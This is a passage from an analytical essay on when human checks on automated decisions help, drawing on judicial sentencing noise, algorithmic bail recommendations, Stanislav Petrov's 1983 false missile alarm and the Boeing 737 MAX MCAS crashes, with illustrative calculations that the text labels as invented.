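Unfairness can come from who gives individual attention as well as from who gets it. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 invented cases. All the judges favoured prison in only three cases. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and two judges' sentences for the same case differed by an average of 3.8 years.

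About half the variance arose because some judges were harsher overall than others. The other half arose because judges reacted differently to particular cases, or perhaps because some were tired or in a bad mood. The judges read short descriptions instead of hearing trials, and federal sentencing guidelines came later, so the figures don't describe American courts today.

Large differences also occur in real cases. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of American asylum decisions, found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants while another in the same building granted it to 88%. It is hard to believe that differences between their cases explain the whole gap.

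Some of this variation may come from disagreement about values. A court could find out how much by giving a judge the same case twice, several months apart, with the names changed. If she gives two very different sentences, her theory of punishment probably isn't the reason. If she is consistent but differs from another judge, the two may disagree about values. Even then, a defendant's sentence depends on which judge is on duty, which is a serious objection to relying on individual judges to supply the values.

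Solove and Matsumi defend some inconsistency among decision-makers because a bias does less harm if only some of them have it. Suppose one hiring manager in five rejects anyone with a career gap. An applicant who took three years off to care for her father can still expect four of five firms to consider her. If all five firms use the same software and it rejects applicants with gaps, none will. This is a good argument against every employer using the same system, but it offers little help to a defendant, who usually appears before only one judge.

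### When a recommendation becomes the default

A judge who disagrees with the values built into an algorithm may still follow its advice to protect herself. If she releases someone the algorithm recommended detaining and he commits a crime, she may get more blame than if she had followed the recommendation.

McLaughlin and Spiess model this by adding a personal cost for any mistake made against the machine's advice. Suppose that a wrongful detention costs 1 and a wrongful release costs 4. The extra costs in this table are invented:

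| Recommendation | Extra cost of a mistake made against it | Highest risk at which the judge releases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/(1 + 4) = 20% |
| Detain | 5 | 1/(1 + 4 + 5) = 10% |
| Release | 1 | (1 + 1)/(1 + 4 + 1) = 33% |

The risk in the last column is the judge's own estimate after she has learned whatever she can from the recommendation. Suppose she concludes from the defendant's answers in court that his risk is 15%. With no recommendation she would release him, but if the algorithm recommends detention she detains him, so what she learned in court doesn't affect the decision. In the gain formula, h and f both fall because she becomes less willing to overrule advice, whether it is bad or good.

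One remedy McLaughlin and Spiess suggest is for the algorithm to recommend detention less often if judges are especially reluctant to overrule a recommendation to detain. Another is for it to give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. The judge then knows that the case is borderline and can use her own evidence without the extra fear of blame.

A policy change in Kentucky provides unusually good evidence that recommendations have an effect separate from that of risk predictions. Albright (2025), *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions there from 2011 to 2013. Judges already had a prediction of each defendant's risk. In June 2011, the state also began recommending that judges not require money bail (a payment for release from jail) if the predicted risk was low or moderate. The state did not change how it calculated risk.

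When judges received a recommendation for low- and moderate-risk cases, decisions without money bail rose by 50% in those cases, compared with high-risk cases, which had no such recommendation. The recommendation was based on a prediction the judges already had, so the change suggests that they cared about more than the information.

Some of that increase came from another part of the new policy, which required judges to consider the predictions that some had been ignoring. Albright estimated that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% for cases near the line between moderate and high risk. It also increased them by about 15 percentage points for minor charges where the defendant had no recorded risk factors, although judges could hardly have learned anything new from the prediction in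 those cases.

Albright says the results are consistent with judges feeling less exposed to blame, though the study did not observe their motives. Judges might also have followed the recommendation because they thought it expressed what the state wanted. The results don't show that bail decisions improved, since that depends on how bad wrongful detentions and wrongful releases are. They do show that whoever draws the line between moderate and high risk can have a large influence on who has to pay bail, even when judges keep full formal authority.

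Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals could discourage disagreement in a more obvious way. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a system in which AI drafts a ruling and a human referee reviews it, to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agrees with the draft signs it, but one who disagrees has to revise it, and the state's employment department then investigates the discrepancy. These investigations could reveal faults in the software, but they also give a busy referee a reason to sign. If the department also investigated a random sample of agreements, referees who disagreed would stand out less, and the department might find errors that referees had missed.

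### Setting the values once

If a recommendation can influence judges this much, perhaps governments should set the values openly and let machines apply them. The housing council could vote to count each child as an extra year of waiting. Anyone could read the rule and campaign to change it, and no family's chances would depend on which officer handled its application. An officer who still ranked families by waiting time alone would be making errors by the public's standard, so p, h and f could be measured again.

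This objection to leaving trade-offs to individual officials largely succeeds when the trade-offs are foreseeable. The public may still be divided over the rule, but an officer has no better claim to settle the matter than an elected council does. The nurse still has a claim to a hearing, because even a well-designed rule can't listen to her or answer for its effect on her.

The policy will also fail to cover some cases. Suppose it assigns the next flat to a woman whose violent former husband lives downstairs. The council never voted on this because nobody thought of it, but almost everyone would agree that she should get a different flat. Like the professor's broken leg, the fact is rare, easy to check and decisive. An officer who knows about it can improve the result by a standard the council would accept.

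Some conflicts are both unforeseen and controversial. Suppose the only ground-floor flat could go to a family with four children or to a man who can no longer climb stairs, and the policy doesn't mention stairs. The housing officer can see that the policy has missed something important, but she has no special authority to choose between the applicants. The council could let her flag the conflict and hold the flat for a few days while a committee decides, then publish the decision as a new rule. If the council also recorded whose cases officers flagged, it could check whether some groups were getting more exceptions than others.

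Huq similarly argues that human decision-makers can work with goals that the law leaves partly open, which allows the law to develop, while designers have to specify a machine's goals fully. He criticises a proposal by Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett for highly detailed automated rules because it assumes that the law pursues a single goal, such as efficiency, and public law rarely does. But he adds that a court or legislature can hold the power to revise a rule, instead of whoever decides each case.

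Ji objects to treating AI as a way of achieving goals people already have, because some people are still forming theirs. A student choosing whether to study computer science may not know what she wants from a career until she has tried one. Ji presents no data, and the argument applies best to choices about a person's own life. It supports leaving the choice with the student, but not adding an official to check it.

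A language model told about the former husband downstairs could probably recognise that exception too. It is less clear whether its judgement is steady enough on contested questions. Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared several models with samples of Americans in a 2025 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Unlike people, most models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question.

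Newer models may behave differently, but the council can easily test this by asking whether the man should get the ground-floor flat, then asking whether he should be refused it. If a model answers "no" both times, it has given no consistent recommendation for an officer to check. An officer who saw only one of the answers might not notice the problem, because a model's moral advice can be persuasive. In another 2025 study, Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated ethical advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more trustworthy and correct than advice from the *New York Times* column *The Ethicist*.

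## Petrov and the Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov had to judge whether American missiles were on their way. This was a question of fact, and disputes about values had little to do with it, because nobody in the Soviet command wanted to start a nuclear war by mistake. People often cite his answer as proof that such decisions need a person. Whether it proves that depends on what he reported, what he knew at the time, and what his superiors would have done if he had reported the opposite.

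### The alarm

Petrov was a lieutenant colonel and software engineer. That night he commanded the shift at Serpukhov-15, a secret bunker south of Moscow. The bunker received signals from Oko ("eye"), a set of satellites that watched American missile fields for the infrared glow of rocket engines. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), ground radar could give Soviet leaders about 15 minutes' warning of an attack, and the satellites could extend that to perhaps 30.

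Oko had a poor record. Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) reports that only seven of the first 13 satellites worked for more than 100 days. Eleven satellites were destroyed by their own self-destruct devices, which went off if a satellite lost contact with the ground. The military put the system on combat duty in 1982, although Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) says it was not fully ready.

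The reconstruction by Forden and colleagues and Petrov's own account in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) together give this sequence:

1. Shortly after midnight, a satellite called Cosmos 1382 was almost exactly in line with the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. High clouds over the base probably acted as a mirror and reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor.
2. A siren sounded in the bunker and a red screen showed the word "launch". The computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest".
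3. A minute later the system reported a second launch, then a third, a fourth and a fifth. The message changed to "missile strike".
4. Petrov phoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a system malfunction.
5. He waited. After 23 minutes nothing had happened, and he knew the alarm was false.

The idea that clouds contributed to the false alarm is an informed guess. It is compatible with Podvig's history, which attributes the alarm to software that couldn't handle reflections of the sun.

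Accounts disagree about whether Petrov made the phone call. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action", and Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, says he decided not to notify his superiors. The BBC article opens by saying that he didn't report the launches, then describes him phoning headquarters. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has published both versions. He reports nothing in *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States* and flags a false alarm in *The Man Who Saved the World*.

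The version with the phone call is much more likely. Petrov described the call to the BBC, to the Associated Press in The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world* (2015), and in a 2004 interview published by the Sun Journal. All three accounts rely on one man's memory decades later, so they don't confirm one another as separate witnesses would. But nobody seems to have had better access to the facts, and the other version may have begun as a loose way of saying that he never reported an attack.

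According to Russia Matters, the computer had already sent the alerts to the General Staff, so saying nothing would not have stopped them. By phoning, Petrov gave headquarters a judgement that the automatic alerts didn't contain.

Petrov also had a personal reason to confirm the attack, because agreeing with the machine would have made him safer from blame, as it does for a judge who follows a recommendation to detain. He told the BBC that nobody would have said a word against him if he had passed the report on. Investigators later reprimanded him for not filling in his logbook during the alarm, when he had an intercom in one hand and a telephone in the other.

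### His reasons as evidence

Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. He had been trained to expect an American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He knew the satellite system was new and had flaws. Ground radar, which he trusted more, showed nothing. He also found it suspicious that the alert had passed all of the system's 28 or 29 checks so easily.

Bayes' rule shows how much such reasons should count. It starts with the odds of an attack before any evidence arrives, then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if there is an attack than if there isn't. All the numbers here are invented:

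| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of an attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| The satellite alarm | 100 | 1 to 10,000 |
| No confirmation from radar | 1/100 | 1 to 1,000,000 |

The alarm raises the estimated probability of an attack 100-fold, but the probability is still very low because it started so low. The absence of missiles on radar then cancels the increase.

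Petrov's distrust of the system lowers the ratio for the alarm. If the satellites would almost certainly detect a real attack, a ratio of 100 means they raise a false alarm about one night in 100. If he had believed they did so only one night in a million, the same alarm would have raised the odds to even. Petrov did say he thought the chances were 50-50, but he was probably describing how uncertain he felt. Given his doubts about the system, the alarm would have brought him to even odds only if he had thought an attack quite likely before the siren sounded.

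The ratio for the radar depends on when Petrov decided. A missile from the United States took about 30 minutes to arrive, and radar gave about 15 minutes' warning, so for roughly the first 15 minutes radar would have shown nothing even during a real attack. A note added to Forden, Podvig and Postol's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001), a reprint of their article, says he judged the alarm false in less than five minutes. Russia Matters says he had 10 minutes to decide. On either figure, the lack of a radar signal was very weak evidence when he picked up the phone and became strong evidence only while he waited afterward. The odds at the time of the call should therefore have stayed near 1 to 10,000.

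Petrov had the missile count immediately. Suppose that one real attack in 1,000 would begin with about five missiles, and that one false alarm in 10 would look like that. That count would then be 100 times less likely in a real attack than in a false alarm, which brings the odds of an attack back to 1 to 1,000,000 without any radar evidence. His reasoning was therefore better than the radar evidence alone would suggest.

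Multiplying by 1/100 again once the radar had been silent for 15 minutes would be a mistake. Radar with gaps in its coverage is more likely to miss a few missiles than several hundred, so its silence is weaker evidence against a small attack. The mistake is a mild form of the double-counting that Amin and colleagues describe.

In 1983 an attack may have seemed much more likely than one in a million. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people, and Soviet leaders feared that a coming NATO exercise might be cover for an invasion. If the starting odds of an attack were 1 to 10,000, the alarm would raise them to 1 to 100, and the small number of missiles would lower them back to 1 to 10,000. Even then, confirming the attack would make sense only if dismissing a real attack were at least 10,000 times as bad as confirming a false one.

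### Whether anyone would have launched

Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces and one of Forden's co-authors, thinks the Soviet Union would not have launched its missiles if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Popular accounts usually assume it would have.

Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's missiles land. Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, argues that this was never the main Soviet plan. The military expected hours or days of rising tension before a war, enough time to protect its forces, and planned to strike back with whatever survived.

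The warning system fits that description. Its satellites could detect launches from American soil but not from submarines at sea, and its radar network had gaps. The system was mainly meant to detect a massive attack, because the military apparently believed that enough weapons would survive a small one to retaliate. So the small number of missiles, which made Petrov doubt the alarm, also made a quick response less necessary.

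Western observers had understandable reasons to think otherwise. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on early warning and on land-based missiles that an enemy could easily destroy in their silos. Such missiles seemed obviously meant for a first strike or for launch on warning, and the United States itself relied on launch on warning to save its land-based missiles.

Podvig also says that Petrov was far from the top. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically, and at least three further levels would have assessed it: the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Petrov could neither order nor forbid a launch. In an interview for *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), Podvig adds that false alarms were fairly common and that officers had procedures for checking them.

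Podvig says that even if every level had believed the alarm, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command, which would have made it possible to transmit a launch order later. The launch order itself would have had to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. He still gives Petrov a lot of credit, because the designers were proud that computers assessed the signals instead of people, and it took courage to tell his superiors that the computers were wrong. Podvig accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

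Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Soviet general, likewise told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited, though for radar confirmation rather than explosions. But Bruce Blair, a nuclear security expert quoted in Forces News' *Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov*, thought that leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Shuster (2017), in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*, also says they would have launched while the American missiles were in the air.

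The recollections of Ivan Yesin, a Soviet officer who worked at the headquarters of the missile forces that autumn, give Blair some support. He says in Flashback Television's *1983 The Brink of Apocalypse* that leaders took at least three or four minutes to decide in exercises. Missile officers most feared that the general secretary would take too long. That suggests some of them hoped to launch before the enemy's missiles landed. But Yesin was mostly discussing missiles fired from Europe, which would have arrived in six to eight minutes. He also says that Soviet missiles based in Asia would have struck back anyway, and that he can only speculate about what the leadership would have done.

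Podvig has the better evidence, because he can point to how the Soviet Union built its sensors and forces, while Blair was predicting how frightened people would behave. But leaders might not follow a plan to wait. Sweeney describes an American computer error in 1979 that reported 2,200 Soviet missiles. Later checks by radar and satellite showed that there was no attack, but by then the United States was already preparing its bombers.

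### How the case scores

| Feature | On the night | Case for a human check |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | The software couldn't handle the reflections, but Petrov could see that five missiles made little sense | Strong |
| Time | 5 to 10 minutes, enough to compare a few facts and phone headquarters | Fairly strong |
| Error rate | Serious false alarms were rare, but real attacks were far rarer | Strong |
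| Reversibility | Nobody could call back a launched missile | Strong |
| Safe default | Waiting was safe if enough Soviet weapons would survive an attack | Strong if Podvig is right |
| Independent evidence | Knowledge of how a war would probably begin, and later radar | Strong |

Petrov had to judge only alarms, almost all of which were false, whereas a pharmacist who checks every prescription sees mostly correct doses. If the odds that an alarm is real are 1 to 10,000, the error rate p among alarms is about 99.99%, so the officer rarely has a correct alarm to overturn.

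For the same reason, Petrov's success is poor evidence of how well he could tell true alarms from false ones. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would also have been right that night, so Petrov's reasons are better evidence of his skill than the result is. The case is evidence about h, because he caught one error, but it can't show f, how often he would have dismissed a real attack.

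The higher this case scores for a safe default, the less decisive Petrov probably was. If Soviet forces could survive an attack and strike back, he could call the alarm false at little risk, because radar or the explosions would soon have shown if he was wrong. But his superiors could also have waited safely, and probably would have. If they had to launch within minutes or lose their missiles, his report mattered much more, but wrongly calling the alarm false could have left the Soviet Union unable to retaliate.

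If Petrov's judgment decided the outcome, the case supports keeping someone at that desk with the authority to declare the computer wrong, but it also shows how much depended on which officer was there. Petrov had worked on Oko's software and written the emergency protocol. He told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers who would have reported an attack. If he was right about them, any of them would have satisfied a rule requiring an officer on duty, but would have sent the false alarm up the chain with a person's endorsement.

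If Petrov was one check among several, his contribution depended on how likely the others were to fail. Suppose each of the three levels above him would have caught the error 90% of the time, independently of the others. All three would then have missed it one time in 1,000. If Petrov's confirmation had made them trust the alarm, so that each caught the error only half the time, all three would have missed it one time in eight. Lowering the risk of a nuclear war by even one in 1,000 would easily justify an officer's salary. But on this account, much of the protection came from having several checks, sensors that worked in different ways, and a plan that let leaders wait for proof.

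Soviet programmers also rewrote the warning system's software to filter out such reflections. According to Forden and colleagues, in 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic to watch the same missile fields from a second angle. Sunlight could no longer cause a false alarm in both views at once, so the next officer on duty could compare them within minutes of a launch, long before radar could help.

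## The 737 MAX crashes, and what separates them from Petrov's case

Petrov doubted a false alarm and waited for better evidence. The crews of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019 also had a computer acting on a false reading, but this computer was moving the tail of their aircraft. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

### What MCAS did

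The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it, and in some conditions they tend to push the nose further up when the angle of attack is already high. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally adjust, or "trim", the stabiliser so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column.

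The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigators, explains how the original version worked:

1. MCAS could act only when the autopilot was off and the flaps, which pilots extend from the wings for take-off and landing, were fully retracted.
2. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to make MCAS trim the nose down.
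3. When the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high 5 seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

When a sensor was stuck at a high reading, the third step never happened and the fourth could repeat indefinitely. Pilots could end the cycle by using two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, and then trim by turning a wheel by hand. An existing procedure for a "runaway stabilizer" included these actions. Extending the flaps would also have stopped MCAS, but a pilot had to know about MCAS to understand why.

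### Three flights

The fault first appeared the day before the first crash, when the same aircraft flew as Lion Air flight 043. This table combines the NTSB's account with *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report by KNKT, Indonesia's transport-safety investigators.

| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor's reading above the right's | About 20° | About 20° | 59° |
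| Automatic nose-down movements with flaps retracted | Several | 27 | 3 |
| Pilots' first nose-up trim | After a 10-second movement | 11 seconds after the first movement began | About 12 seconds after the first movement began |
| Cutout switches | Used, reversed, then used again | Not used | Used, then apparently reversed |
| Outcome | Landed safely | 189 dead | 157 dead |

Before flight 043, an engineer had replaced the left sensor with one that was misaligned by about 21°. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started as the aircraft took off and continued until landing. Warnings indicated that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. The captain had discussed the new sensor with the engineer. He handed control to the first officer and confirmed on a standby display that his own instruments were the faulty ones.

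After three automatic nose-down movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain decided the stabiliser was running away and used the cutout switches to turn off its motor. When he turned the motor back on, the nose-down trim returned almost immediately, so he switched it off again and the crew trimmed by hand.

A third pilot, an off-duty first officer, was sitting in the cockpit. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) says that this extra set of eyes "seems to have been crucial". KNKT's more restrained account says that he warned the captain that the aircraft was diving while the captain was reaching for a checklist, and later helped monitor the flight path and the radio. KNKT credits the captain with recognising the runaway stabiliser. The third pilot probably helped, since he could watch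 the aircraft while the others were busy, but one flight can't show that the crew would have failed without him.

The crew landed safely, but the next crew got no warning. The captain reported the disagreeing instruments, but not the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches, and he returned the switches to normal after landing. The manager who received his report treated it as a routine technical problem. An organisation that relies on people to correct a machine's errors needs to hear about those corrections, or it may keep using a failing machine.

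On flight 610 the next morning, the captain asked for the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed about a minute after take-off. The first officer took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find the checklist and start reading it. Meanwhile, MCAS pushed the nose down once. The captain asked for the flaps, and extending them stopped MCAS for more than two minutes. The crew then retracted the flaps without any recorded discussion, and MCAS started again.

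Over the next five minutes, MCAS trimmed the nose down 21 times, about once every 15 seconds, and the captain brought it back up each time. He never told the first officer he was having to do this. After he handed over control, MCAS activated five more times. During the first four activations, it trimmed the nose down for a total of 23 seconds, while the first officer trimmed it up for 10. The first officer pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force. The certification rules KNKT quotes allow a maximum of 75 pounds for brief two-handed use. The aircraft hit the sea about a minute after he took control.

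The Ethiopian crew had information the Lion Air crews lacked. Four months earlier, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had issued an emergency directive describing the fault and telling pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The Ethiopian pilots discussed the switches and apparently used them after the second nose-down movement. But the captain had not fully trimmed the nose back up first, so they still had to pull hard on the column, and according to KNKT's summary of the preliminary findings, trimming by hand did not work. About half a minute before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests someone had turned the motor back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

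The crew diagnosed the problem correctly, but this aircraft still crashed. When people take over from automation, the catch rate depends on every later action as well as on recognising the error. By the time the crew cut the power, the remaining task was much harder than flipping two switches.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

When Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS activating wrongly, it assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, immediately re-trim to relieve the force, and follow memorised procedures. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions. Boeing classified the hazard as "major", meaning it could reduce control or increase the crew's workload. This class was less serious than "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

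The class determines how reliable the equipment has to be. Under the usual guidance, a major failure may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one only about once in a billion. Suppose a false MCAS activation happens once in 100,000 hours and causes a crash whenever the crew responds badly. To keep crashes within the catastrophic limit, crews would have to respond well 9,999 times out of 10,000. American nuclear regulators once assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful first minutes of an emergency. If crews failed at that rate, crashes would be 100 times more frequent than the limit allows.

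Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but the test moved the stabiliser without simulating the failed sensor that would cause the movement. The pilots felt the nose drop and the column get heavier. The stick shaker did not activate and they got no warnings about speed or altitude, though the same failed sensor would have set off all of these. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once might affect pilots' responses.

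In 2016, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser at low speed, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. It kept the "major" class because it considered the high-speed case more serious, and that case had hardly changed. Boeing also expected pilots to recognise "continuous" nose-down trim as a runaway stabiliser. On the accident flights, the trim stopped when the pilots used their switches and resumed several seconds later, so it may have looked less like the emergency in their manuals.

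People often say that Boeing assumed pilots would respond within a few seconds. The best-known figure comes from the House Transportation Committee, whose 2020 report says federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The NTSB's report gives no number, only the assumption of "immediate action". KNKT mentions three seconds as the length of a stabiliser movement that Boeing assessed, not as a response time.

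The captains' reaction times in the two accidents were close to the test pilot's. The Lion Air captain began trimming up 11 seconds after the first MCAS movement began, and the Ethiopian captain after about 12. In both cases, the movement had ended by then. These times cover only the first correction. Even the crew of flight 043, who eventually chose the right procedure, cut off the trim more than two minutes after reporting an instrument failure to air traffic control.

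### Who or what failed

One reading of the crashes is that people failed as a safeguard, and a good deal of evidence supports it. The crew of flight 043 landed an aircraft with the same misaligned sensor. On flight 610, the first officer didn't know the emergency steps he should have memorised, and his training records already mentioned difficulty handling aircraft. The captain gave him control without explaining that the aircraft needed constant trimming. KNKT also found that the pilots had not discussed the aircraft's earlier problems before take-off.

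Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the pilots' actions in the Ethiopian crash. The Ethiopian final report, EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), examined training and crew decisions as well as the design. But it gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS because of a false sensor reading, a finding reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB (2022) accepted the role of MCAS but argued that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered. It published these comments itself after the Ethiopians left them out of the report. The NTSB (2023) repeated its complaint that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance.

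The other reading is that the designers relied on a safeguard they hadn't properly tested. Boeing had left MCAS out of the Lion Air pilots' manuals and training. Every 737 MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but because of a software error the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought. Pilots following the checklist were supposed to treat a speed reading as unreliable if it was off by more than 20 knots, but on flight 610 the two readings differed by about 15.

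Both readings can be true, and Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that KNKT listed nine contributing factors instead of one cause. But the second is more useful to a designer. Knowing that a better crew might have survived is little help in designing an aircraft for thousands of crews, including tired ones and ones with poor training records. If the design is safe only when pilots respond quickly and correctly, the designer needs to find out how often ordinary pilots do that while alarms are sounding. All three crews, including the one that landed, responded differently from how Boeing had assumed they would.

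### The redesign

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide for about 20 months. The FAA (2022) lists the problems it considered, including the reliance on a single sensor, the repeated commands, the amount of nose-down trim and the crew's ability to recognise and respond to the fault. Boeing described its main changes to MCAS in 2019:

- MCAS acts only if both sensors agree.
- It acts only once in response to a false reading.
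- It can't move the stabiliser so far that pilots are unable to override it with the control column.

Boeing also revised the manuals and pilot training.

In the gain formula, the second sensor lowers p. If each sensor gave a falsely high reading once in 100,000 hours, independently of the other, both would do so in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The real risk is higher because ice or a maintenance mistake could affect both. The other two changes lower Ce. Pilots can now hold the nose up with the column while they work out what is wrong, so a false activation they don't understand is much less likely to be fatal.

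Pilots still have to fly the aircraft without MCAS when the sensors disagree, and they still have the cutout switches. But the design depends much less on them diagnosing a fault while struggling to control the aircraft. Soviet engineers had made a similar change after 1983 by adding a satellite with a second view of the American missile fields. Both changes kept the human check but allowed the machine to catch more of its own errors.

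### The two cases side by side

| Feature | Petrov | The 737 MAX crews |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Sunlight produced a false signal that the software couldn't handle | A failed sensor produced a false signal that MCAS couldn't detect |
| Time | 5 to 10 minutes to judge | More than 9 minutes on flight 610 after MCAS first activated, with constant interruptions |
| Error rate | Almost any launch alarm was likely to be false | Almost any MCAS activation on an ordinary flight was likely to be false |
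| Reversibility | Nobody could recall a missile | Nobody could undo a crash |
| Effect of doing nothing | His superiors would probably have waited | The aircraft would have dived |
| Independent evidence | The small number of missiles, and later radar | The other pilot's instruments and a standby display |
| Knowledge of the system | He had worked on its software | The Lion Air crews didn't know MCAS existed |
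| Task | Report a judgement | Diagnose the fault while flying the aircraft |

Both cases involved novelty and irreversible stakes, so neither feature separates them. The error rate doesn't either. Airliners very rarely reach the angle of attack that MCAS was built for, especially with the flaps retracted and a pilot flying by hand, so a crew that knew about MCAS would have had good reason to distrust it, just as Petrov distrusted an alarm about an unlikely attack.

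Petrov had minutes to decide, and the crew of flight 610 had about as long between the first false activation of MCAS and the crash, but the crew could use less of that time. The captain had to counter MCAS about four times a minute, the first officer was reading a checklist for a different problem, and air traffic control gave them eight changes of heading. Petrov had a siren and a telephone to deal with, but he didn't have to keep an aircraft under control while he thought.

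The consequences of doing nothing are a better candidate for what separates the two cases. If Podvig is right about Soviet plans, an officer who froze at Petrov's desk would probably not have started a war. If he is wrong, the cases differ less. On flight 610, the first officer responded, but not strongly enough, and the aircraft crashed within a minute. Boeing's redesign gives this explanation some support, because its engineers could make the aircraft safer without finding better pilots, by making a slow or confused response less dangerous.

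The 737 MAX crews also had some independent evidence, so it explains the difference between the two Lion Air flights better than the difference between Petrov and the pilots. The captain of flight 043 knew about the replaced sensor and used the other displays to work out which instruments were wrong. The pilots of flight 610 asked air traffic control for their altitude and speed, but the information available to the controller was mostly not independent evidence. The altitude came from the aircraft's own equipment, and radar could measure only the aircraft's speed over the ground.

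The two Lion Air flights are easier to compare with each other than with Petrov's case in 1983. They involved the same aircraft and the same bad sensor less than a day apart, while Petrov's job differed from the pilots' in nearly every way. But the two flights still differed in the pilots' skill, what they knew beforehand and whether a third pilot was present. With only one flight of each kind, we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the outcome.

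### What famous cases leave out

Petrov's case became famous because he was right, and the 737 MAX cases because the aircraft crashed. Studying cases chosen by how they ended tells us little about how often people succeed. Suppose crews meet a certain fault 1,000 times, handle it 990 times, and crash the other 10. A historian who studies only the crashes will find a success rate of zero, while one who studies only a celebrated rescue will find a rate of 100%.

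Flight 043 was a success that almost went unnoticed. The captain's report made the flight sound routine, and investigators reconstructed it only because the same aircraft crashed the next day. If an engineer had found the bad sensor that night, hardly anyone outside the airline would have heard of the flight.

KNKT cites Boeing records of 27 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which a 737's stick shaker activated falsely during or soon after take-off. Eighteen returned to their departure airport, three diverted, five continued to their destinations, and the crew's decision on one was unknown. These flights suggest that crews can usually cope with a false stall warning when the automation isn't also pushing the nose down. But the records can't provide a success rate, because they include flight 043 but omit flight 610, which had the same warning in 2018 and crashed.

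Hindsight also makes the right action look easier than it was. Someone reading about the accident already knows that the left sensor was wrong and that the cutout switches mattered. The pilots had to work this out while one warning indicated that they were about to stall and others indicated that their instruments disagreed. No warning identified the faulty sensor. When pilots later repeated flight 610 in Boeing's simulator, they said the calls from air traffic control added significantly to their workload.

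The missing denominator is the number of times that crews deal with a fault and land normally. A working group from the FAA and the aviation industry reported in 2013 that crews had to manage an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights, based on observers who rode in cockpits. In a 2019 NASA report, Jon Holbrook and colleagues used that figure to compare successes with accidents over ten years:

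| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Flights | 244 million |
| Flights with a malfunction, at 20% | About 49 million |
| Accidents | 388 |
| Accidents due to human error, assuming 80% | About 310 |
| Malfunctions managed for each such accident | About 157,000 |

This calculation usefully corrects the impression that accident reports give, but it doesn't show that pilots catch 156,999 of every 157,000 malfunctions. Many of the malfunctions would have harmed nobody even if the pilots had ignored them. Some of the accidents involved no malfunction, so the two totals don't describe successes and failures at the same task. The calculation also leaves out f, because it doesn't count how often pilots interfered with equipment that was working properly without causing an accident.

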